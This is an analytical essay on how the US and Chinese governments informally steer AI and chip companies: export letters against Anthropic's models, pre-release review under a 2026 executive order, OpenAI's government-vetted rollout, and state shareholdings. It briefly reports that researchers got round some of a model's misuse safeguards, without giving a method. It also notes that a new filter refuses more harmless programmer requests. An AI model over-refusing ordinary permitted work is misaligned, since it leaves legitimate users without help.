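There is less evidence that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic changed competitors' policies. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, two years before the dispute. If Hegseth was right that no other vendor had raised these concerns, other vendors had few comparable limits to remove. OpenAI's surveillance terms became stricter in the days after the designation, when it faced public pressure. Its contract might have been stricter still if Anthropic had not just been expelled, but no published document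 shows what OpenAI asked for and failed to get.

Companies and their staff say they are afraid. In an interview carried by Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, one person in the contracting industry told Nextgov/FCW that firms feared losing work over past decisions or public stances rather than poor performance. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs for Anthropic in their personal capacities. Lin's ruling cites similar fears from trade associations and AI researchers, but contains no example of a competitor that weakened a safeguard as a result.

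The Pentagon has meanwhile made it harder for AI companies to refuse its demands. Michael said in May that the Pentagon had depended on a single AI vendor and would "never again" do so. Anthropic could hold out for two restrictions partly because the military relied on its model alone for a time. A company that insists on similar limits in future will be easier to replace.

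## Government influence over model releases in the United States

In the spring of 2026, American officials outside the Pentagon began to want a say in when the public could use a model, not just how the military could use it. They were reacting to Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April and gave only to selected organisations because of its ability to find and exploit flaws in software. By early May, some officials were arguing for a system in which the government would see new models first but could not block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

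### The order Trump cancelled and then signed

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the Oval Office for the following afternoon, when President Trump was to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some guests were already on planes. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had phoned the president that morning without telling other officials. Sacks reportedly said the industry worried that a "voluntary" review might turn into de facto licensing, in which companies need official approval in practice though no law requires it. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

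This time the industry put informal pressure on the state. Trump's supporters disagreed about the order. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, reportedly favoured it, and a few days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the Trump-supporting right had called for mandatory testing.

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, identifies two changes. The draft had offered the government up to 90 days with a new model, and the signed order cut this to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The signed order also added the commerce secretary, whose role soon became important, to the officials to consult.

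Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to produce a voluntary framework and a classified benchmark of how good a model is at hacking. The director of the NSA decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model", the kind the government wants to review. A model that was dangerous in biology but weak at hacking would apparently not be covered. Because the threshold is secret, a developer may have to show officials its model to find out whether it is covered.

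Under the framework, developers can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organisations that the government helps to choose and that get access before the general release. The order doesn't limit how long this partner stage can last, though news reports often treat the 30 days as the whole delay. If officials took all 30 days and the partners then had the model for two weeks, the public would wait 44 days.

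The order also contains the clause that Sacks's critics thought would answer him, under which nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause stops officials from using section 3 as the basis for such a requirement, but it does not stop them from using powers they already have, which section 5 expressly preserves. Under section 5, the order also gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

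A voluntary review also works only if the important developers take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the review would have gaps if these developers declined, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. Officials who believe in the review therefore have a reason to discourage developers from declining.

### The letter that took two models offline

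A week after the order, on 9 June, Anthropic launched two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had heavy safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Before the launch, the company let American and British government testers attack Fable 5's safeguards. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to Anthropic as saying the government had approved the release.

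The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On Friday 12 June, officials phoned Anthropic. According to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company said that officials gave no details on the first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. At 5:21 that afternoon, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

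The directive to Anthropic was an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that it needs an export licence for a given item. Most export controls are published rules that bind every exporter, but a letter lets the department act against a single company within a day, without publishing anything. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip companies about particular buyers in China, often ahead of a public rule.

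Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. He wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), he did not describe the weakness that had prompted him to act.

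Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses, but an address doesn't reveal the nationality of someone in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order about foreigners therefore cut off Americans too, without the Commerce Department having to claim that it could ban the models outright.

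### Why export lawyers thought the letter was new

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in certain countries.

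The law firm Mayer Brown found several problems with this in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department appeared to be treating a model itself as controlled technology, which it had not done before. A Biden-era rule from January 2025 had covered only model weights, and the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce it. The legal definition of technology covers information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

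His treatment of remote access was a bigger departure. Fable 5's users send it requests over the internet and receive answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that this kind of access to software is not an export unless the user also receives its code or underlying technology. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the department's website. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would make little sense if the department already had that power. Finally, the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, whereas the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

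Mayer Brown accepted that the risk had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities. A foreign spy who can use a model through a browser has little need for the weights, so there are good reasons to control access somehow, but they are mainly reasons for Congress to pass the bill. The department did not answer when Reuters asked about its authority. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick similar questions six days after the letter, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

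### Was Anthropic reckless?

An unnamed senior official told FOX Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls. The government says it had told Anthropic that the launch would be the first test of the new executive order, and that the company then dismissed its concerns and said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. People on Anthropic's side denied nearly all of this. They said that there was no retreat, that the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that nobody refused to fix anything.

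No recording of the calls is public, so outsiders cannot tell who was rude to whom, but the letter does not cite conduct on the calls as the reason for the controls. The regulation let Lutnick act on a risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and a company's slowness to engage is poor evidence of that risk. Yet officials told FOX Business that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply. If so, the department was using its power over exports to obtain cooperation. That comes close to what CELE's essay calls blackmail, the use of a real power for a purpose it was not meant for. A more generous reading is that officials had a few hours to judge a possible threat, and a company that seemed unworried gave them less reason to rely on its promises.

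Administration officials believed that Amazon and five other companies had used Fable 5 to access the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the Amazon report showed only minor results. It ran the same tasks on older and weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could reproduce the most worrying result. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. The company also reported that researchers at CAISI had tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

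The published evidence favors Anthropic's side of the dispute, but most of it came from Anthropic. CAISI could have settled the matter by publishing a page of test results, but officials had told it in June to stop publishing. A suspension of a few days while testers checked the Amazon report would have been easy to defend, but the controls lasted 18 days.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to stop dangerous releases, provided that a statute created the power and the process was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". The company objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow weakness, and warned that the same standard would halt nearly every new model in the industry.

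### How the controls came off

In the first days after the letter, Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* describes a second letter, which Lutnick sent on 26 June. This letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff and for the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place.

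The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which is understandable because officials knew who would be using it. The public version had better protections, but its users were unknown. By this point, though, the government had partly shifted from judging a model's safety to choosing a company's customers.

A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, lists the three commitments Anthropic made in return, as Lutnick recorded them. The company would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for this and future releases, and tell it about malicious activity. The department could bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick gave no criteria for deciding whether either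 condition had been met and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. He addressed the letter to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, rather than Amodei, whom the administration had often attacked.

Anthropic's own list of its commitments is longer. The company said it would give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and would assign staff to help with the tests. It would also share its findings about misuse, set aside computing power for government research, and work on a common industry standard. Some of this continued nearly two years of work with government testers. But the executive order presents early access as voluntary for developers, and Anthropic published its promise on the day the government lifted the controls.

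Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it refuses harmless requests from programmers more often than before. If weaker models really could do the same things, most of those extra refusals added very little security.

### Twenty approved customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing its next model, GPT-5.6, while Anthropic's models were offline. It had started working with officials on the release before the shutdown and had let them preview the model. Even so, the national cyber director's office and the White House's science and technology office asked OpenAI to release it first to a small set of approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Its source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick, who discussed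 the launch with Sam Altman on 24 June, wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

The next day Altman told his staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. The first group had 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI sent officials the names and got feedback on them. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), mentioned only partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which implies much less government control than customer-by-customer approval. The memo is probably the more accurate description, since Altman was explaining the arrangement to people who had to work within it.

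OpenAI also wrote in the announcement that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. It said it had agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 did not reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety policy treats as critical. OpenAI gave its own reason for a phased release, saying that no benchmark can anticipate every use of a model. But Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had been planning an "open access launch" until the government's request, so the request did change the company's release plan.

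CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. That day Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Bessent and others (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He did not describe any of them, so nobody outside the talks can tell whether they fixed serious weaknesses or were cosmetic. He approved of government testing if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next one to go more smoothly.

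Anthropic's experience helps to explain why OpenAI agreed. In hindsight, OpenAI lost 13 days of full sales by complying, while Anthropic lost 18 because of the letter. Judged by days alone, complying made sense only if OpenAI put the chance of similar treatment for refusing above 72% (13 divided by 18). But withdrawing a model that customers already depend on does more damage than launching one late. If a day of withdrawal does three times as much damage as a day of delay, the break-even chance falls to 24%. Two weeks after Lutnick's letter, many executives would have put the risk above that, even if no official had mentioned it.

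Because the administration treated OpenAI more gently, some suspected it of retaliating against Anthropic, which it was still fighting in court over the Pentagon's blacklisting. The difference in treatment doesn't establish this, because Anthropic's model was already in public use when the government heard of a weakness, while OpenAI's had not launched and officials could still ask the company to wait. The limits on GPT-5.6 are, if anything, evidence that officials were reacting to what the models could do. The dispute with Anthropic may still have affected how quickly they turned to the harsher measure.

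### A rulebook that only participants can read

The 60-day period ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework was complete, but did not say what was in it or who had seen it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). On 4 August officials went through it with staff from more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The officials did not plan to publish it and would give details only to the companies taking part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The executive order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework.

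Outsiders therefore rely on accounts from people who were briefed. Those people told Axios that a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) adds that "state of the art" had no clear definition. Companies submit their models voluntarily, and the government reviews them under agreed security terms. It was unclear who would count as a trusted partner.

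It was also unclear who was in charge. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reported that the White House had named no single department or official to run the process. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was leading it jointly with Bessent and Lutnick. People at the meeting were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the framework was finished.

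The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. It also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). This is backwards from a security point of view, because a check before release matters more for open models. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 or add a filter to it, but no developer can recall an open model from the people who have copied it.

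The exemption for open models makes more sense as a judgement about who would cooperate. Many of the leading open models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, and a source told Axios that the arrangement depends on companies wanting to be in the American government's "good graces". Chinese developers have little reason to want that, so a review of open models would slow down only the American ones. The exemption also poses little security risk as long as open models are less capable than the best closed ones. Officials seem to have had their own doubts about it, since they told the companies that they were considering extending the arrangement to open models (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

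Secrecy may defeat the framework's purpose. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported a worry that companies outside the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) quotes a broader complaint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules for advanced AI: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." The administration has a fair case for hiding the test questions and perhaps the threshold, because both might help an attacker or a developer trying to cheat, but it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how long a review takes or which official approves it.

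The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it.

Much less is public about releases after July than about the two in June. The best evidence is the senior official's remark, during September's dispute over British testing, that American testers went first on every new frontier model. If that was accurate, review before release had become routine by autumn. The remark does not show whether officials asked for changes to a later model, cut its list of first customers or delayed it. Through November, the Commerce Department does not appear to have sent another letter like the one Anthropic received, but such letters are private, and the public might not hear of one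 that a company obeyed quietly.

### Does this amount to licensing?

In July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that OpenAI had a "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies".

This is right as a statement of the law on GPT-5.6, since OpenAI would have broken no rule by releasing the model to everyone on 26 June. But it doesn't describe the case of Anthropic, which literally needed a licence for 18 days. A company that can't tell foreign users from American ones can't release a model without such a licence, even if officials could say that it covers only foreign users. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces a later post in which Lutnick wrote that his department had worked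 with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

The reply also fits badly with OpenAI's behaviour. If the company alone had decided the timing, it could have launched as planned and would not have needed a "path to broader availability". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Yicai that the result was a system of "soft compliance" that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides a model is a security risk.

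Critics from across the political spectrum say the US government has created an informal licensing system for AI models. Dean Ball, who advised Trump on AI, said that an "informal" system with no consistent rules had existed since Mythos. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to burden companies more than Biden's policy had. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Conner for the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the left, makes this argument at the greatest length. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did. He thinks Congress should let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and review by the courts.

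Conner is most worried about abuse. Officials could, for instance, secretly give one political party's staff early access to a powerful model and refuse it to the other's. He presents this as a hypothetical, and nobody has produced evidence of anything like it. But the process would do little to expose such a decision, as a comparison with the basic requirements of accountability makes plain:

| | Letters to Anthropic | GPT-5.6 request | August framework |
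|---|---|---|---|
| Known rule | Broad legal powers, no criteria for this use | None | Only participants can read it |
| Named decision-maker | Lutnick | Two White House offices | NSA director for the threshold, otherwise unclear |
| Stated reasons | Foreign military intelligence | Security, through an unnamed source | Unknown |
| Record | Letters that reporters have seen | Memo and OpenAI's announcement | Unpublished |
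| Someone who can reverse it | Lutnick, possibly a court | Unclear | Unclear |

The formal measure was more accountable than the informal one. Lutnick's letters were harsher than the request to OpenAI, but he signed them, gave at least one reason and created a written record that a judge could read.

Some evidence counts against the word "licensing". Both cases come from a single month, before the framework existed, and OpenAI described its arrangement as a short-term step. The review covers only a few closed frontier models. More importantly, no company has publicly skipped the review and suffered for it. Anthropic let government testers examine Fable 5 before the launch, so its case can't show what happens to a developer that refuses to take part.

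A licence also protects the company that holds it. A broadcaster can plan around its licence, and the government has to give reasons and follow a procedure to revoke it. Anthropic reportedly had the government's approval on 9 June and lost the use of both models three days later. OpenAI's clearance in July came with no public promise that it would last. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, at least, the companies carried much of the burden of a licensing system with little of its security.

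Sacks was therefore right in May that something like licensing was coming, but wrong about its source. Lutnick's letter relied on a 2018 statute, and he could have sent it even if Trump had never signed the order.

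## State shareholdings, party committees and unwritten instructions

The Commerce Department, which sent the export letters to Anthropic, also owns nearly a tenth of the American chipmaker Intel. A state can gain influence inside a company by buying shares or by placing an organisation there, as the Communist Party does in Chinese firms. China has used both methods for longer than the United States, alongside private instructions much like the American requests to OpenAI.

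### How a 1% stake works in China

Britain invented the golden share, a small holding with special rights, during the privatisations of the 1980s. European governments still use it, often for narrow purposes. For example, Britain can veto a move of Royal Mail's headquarters or tax residence, and France secured a board seat when an American firm bought half of a Sanofi subsidiary (Caixin Global, 2026).

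China's leaders took up the idea of golden shares in 2013, at first as a way for the state to sell majority holdings without losing all control. Regulators then applied it to private companies in which the state had owned no shares. In 2016 the media regulator advised state investors to ask for a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times report carried by the NZ Herald. In 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, ordered all online news services to adopt the system, according to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024). By 2021 the state was also buying stakes in companies that hold a lot of data, such as a truck-hailing platform, according to The China Project's *China may be taking influential stakes in more U.S.-listed companies* (2021).

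Weibo, a social media company listed on Nasdaq, has one of the better-documented deals. In April 2020 an investor named WangTouTongDa paid 10.7 million yuan (about $1.5 million) for 1% of Weimeng, the Chinese company that holds Weibo's licence to provide content online. According to Weibo's *Form 20-F*, its annual report for American investors, the stake still lets WangTouTongDa appoint one of Weimeng's three directors and veto "certain matters related to content decision" and some future fundraising, even if the other two directors disagree.

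The investor was probably paying for those rights rather than for profits, because contracts pass nearly all of Weimeng's earnings to Weibo. Weimeng's other four shareholders, who work for Weibo or its parent, have pledged their shares and signed over their votes to Weibo. WangTouTongDa has done neither, so Weibo cannot vote its 1% or force a sale.

Weibo's account of the deal calls WangTouTongDa only a "third-party" holder, so an investor reading it would not learn who the holder is. WangTouTongDa belongs to a fund that the internet regulator and the finance ministry set up in 2017, according to *China's golden tech grab*, a commentary in the Oman Observer. Weibo's account also doesn't list the content decisions that the veto covers.

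The same fund has invested in more than 40 technology companies, including SenseTime, an AI company, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models. Most of these holdings do not seem to be golden shares, though the fund or its affiliates have a board seat at ByteDance too. In January 2023 an entity under the fund took a 1% stake in an Alibaba subsidiary, which appointed a director with the same name as a mid-level official at the internet regulator, Zhou Mo.

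It is hard to measure whether such shares change what a company does, because Chinese platforms had to obey censors long before the state bought 1% of them. A convincing study would track how much companies deleted before and after the state bought in, and compare them with similar companies in which it bought no shares. Published studies like this are hard to find. The Oman Observer commentary suggests that the arrangement benefits both sides, partly because it may spare a company some regulatory trouble. Weibo's experience doesn't fit this very well. In December 2021, twenty months after the deal, the internet regulator fined it 3 million yuan over illegal content, and disclosed that the regulator's Beijing office had already penalised it 44 times that year.

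There is a clearer US case of a golden share changing a company's decision. The US government took a golden share in U.S. Steel when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company (Fortune, 2025). In September 2025, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told its chief executive that he would use the government's veto.

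### What party committees do

Communist Party committees are far more common in Chinese companies than golden shares. The party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, and Chinese company law requires the firm to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state-owned company, the committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. A private company's committee has no such right, and its official duties are to promote party policy, see that the company obeys the law, and lead the trade union and youth league.

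A party committee without a vote can still matter if its secretary is a senior manager. Having a committee also gives the company a way to show loyalty. In April 2018 regulators shut down ByteDance's joke-sharing app. Within a day the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised and promised to strengthen party-building and expand its content review staff from 6,000 to 10,000. The threat came from the regulators' power to close apps, and Zhang offered a stronger party organisation as part of his effort to placate them. Outsiders seldom learn much more about what these committees do, since they don't publish minutes.

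### Instructions that nobody publishes

Chinese regulators also steer companies through meetings and phone calls, a practice known as window guidance. A recent example involves the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market. Soon after the US government licensed its sale in August 2025, news reports described Chinese officials discouraging companies from buying it. That November Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that "sizable purchase orders never materialized", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). She blamed both geopolitics and stronger competition in China, so the guidance may not have been the only cause.

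The pattern continued with the H200, a more powerful chip. By May 2026 the United States had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports (MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026)). In July Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number. Each company had to request approval and state how many chips it wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

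ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in the first deliveries, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The United States had licensed each company to buy what is thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In September, China's industry ministry reportedly asked ByteDance and Alibaba for their plans to buy another Nvidia chip, the RTX PRO 5500, and told some companies that it intended to approve the purchases.

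Chinese officials do not appear to have confirmed any of this guidance. *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) says Reuters could not immediately verify the September report. But Nvidia has confirmed part of the story. A spokesperson complained of "China's own limits on US imports", and the company reported that its first H200 shipments to China, in the quarter to 26 July, made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue. Its next forecast assumed no data-centre revenue from China (TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026)). These figures fit the reports of official limits, but they don't show who set the limits or how they were worded.

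Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" for its AI companies while still aiming for self-sufficiency in chips. Leaving such limits unwritten suits both aims, because officials can tighten or loosen them from month to month without announcing a change of policy. But the companies have to plan data centres around a limit they can't look up or appeal.

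There is less evidence of informal travel restrictions. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The Chinese government does not appear to have published or confirmed such a rule.

### The American stake in Intel

In August 2025 President Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. About two weeks later he announced that the United States "fully owns and controls 10%" of the company (Fortune, 2025). Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors filed within days, describes a much more limited arrangement.

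The government paid with $8.9 billion that it had already promised Intel, mostly in grants under a 2022 law to support American chipmaking. In return, the Commerce Department would get up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company. It has no board seat and no special right to information. The shares are ordinary voting shares, although Lutnick had said beforehand that they would be non-voting (Fortune (2025)). The department must vote them as Intel's board recommends, unless the law forbids it. However, it may vote freely on anything that would break the agreement, make it harder for Intel to comply with the agreement, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government. The last exception is vague enough to cover many kinds of proposals.

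Even without the exceptions, the voting promise reduces other shareholders' influence. If everyone votes, the board starts with the government's 9.9% and needs only about 44.5% of the remaining shares to reach half of the total. This protects Intel's managers from their own investors and gives them more reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

The government also received warrants, which give it the right to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, drops below 51% within five years. Intel's shares traded at $24.80 when the deal was announced, so using the warrants at that price would have given the government a profit of about $1.2 billion at other shareholders' expense. In August 2026 Intel sold new shares at $95, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). At that price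 the profit would be about $18 billion. This potential loss to shareholders discourages Intel from selling the foundry business, even if no official tells it not to.

In exchange for the shares, the department agreed to treat most of Intel's obligations under the original grant as discharged. The state thus became an investor and gave up conditions on how Intel would use public money. By April 2026 the stake had risen 300% in value to about $36 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026).

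### Nvidia and the 15% request

When the US government licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in August 2025, officials wanted 15% of the revenue. Nvidia told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" but had not published a regulation requiring it, and that any such request might expose the company to lawsuits (Fortune (2025)). TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales* quotes the company as saying it did not have to pay "until I see something that is a true regulatory document".

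Nvidia had good legal grounds for refusing to share revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law bars the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application. Nvidia also risked little by refusing at first, because by late August it had shipped nothing under the licences (Capital Brief) and so had no revenue to share.

The written rule came in January 2026, when Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200 and a competing AMD product (The White House (2026)). Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) describes it as largely a condition for letting Nvidia sell to China. The chips incur the tariff when they enter the United States from Taiwan on their way to China, which avoids an open tax on exports. Nvidia ended up with a higher rate than the 15% officials first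 wanted, though for a better chip. But the new charge has a published legal basis and also applies to Nvidia's competitors, and importers can challenge it in court.

### Would the government own part of an AI developer?

On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund", to which OpenAI would donate shares. The administration was already discussing a stake in OpenAI but had not settled the details, according to Chen's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (2026).

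In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*, attributes the proposal to political pressure over the risks of OpenAI's models and over whether Americans should share in the industry's profits. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reports that Altman wanted every leading AI company to give the same share. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026). No AI developer appears to have completed such a deal since.

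The report that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake came out on 2 July, while the company was waiting to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. No public evidence links the stake talks to the delay, and the talks began before officials asked OpenAI to hold the model back. But a deal would have created a conflict of interest by making the government part-owner of a company whose launches it was reviewing. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also raises this conflict.

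The conflict would probably have little effect on a single safety decision. If a delay cost OpenAI $20 million, a government with a 5% stake would bear $1 million of it, a negligible sum for a government. The effect on competition is a bigger worry, because a contract or rule that added $100 billion to OpenAI's value would add $5 billion to the government's holding, giving officials a reason to favour OpenAI over its competitors. Altman's plan for equal stakes would remove most of that bias among the leading companies, but the government would still gain by protecting all of them from newcomers.

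### Are shareholdings easier to hold to account?

Ownership has one clear advantage over a private request, which is that securities law makes a listed company publish important terms. Anyone could check Lutnick's remark about non-voting shares against Intel's filing. Intel also warned its investors that the government's interests might differ from theirs, and that its stake might put off potential partners. The Chinese and American cases compare as follows:

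| | Weibo's 1% holder | US stake in Intel | Chinese guidance on chips | US request for 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints a director? | The holder, one of three | Government has no seat | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Are the rights in writing? | Yes, but Weibo only summarises them | Yes, in a published agreement | Not publicly | No, until the tariff |
| What do investors learn? | The rights, but not clearly the state's role | The terms and the risks | Mostly the effect on sales | That officials "expect" payment |
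| What can the company refuse? | Nothing the veto covers | Most requests, on paper | Very little, apparently | Payment, until a rule exists |

Disclosure explains the differences between the columns as much as ownership does. Weibo's investors can read about a veto without learning that a regulator's fund is behind it, while Nvidia's investors learned of an unwritten American request because the company chose to describe it. An AI developer with no publicly traded securities would generally not have to file anything like Intel's notice, so a state could own part of it on terms that outsiders never see.

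Published terms also don't cover every exchange between a company and a powerful shareholder. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026) reports that Tan phoned Lutnick in August 2026, before announcing the share sale, and that Lutnick approved of the idea. Intel had described the government's ownership as passive (Intel, 2025). Tan may simply have been polite to Intel's largest investor, whose stake the sale would dilute. But Lutnick also runs the department that decides on chip exports, and less than a year earlier the president had wanted Tan to leave his job.

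## Whether informal influence makes AI safer

Officials cite security for most of their requests to AI companies, including requests to delay a launch or give officials a say in who gets a model first. Such a request makes AI safer if it leads the company to find or reduce a danger it would otherwise have left alone. It is better than a public rule if it does this with less harm, counting delays to customers and mistakes that open debate would have caught.

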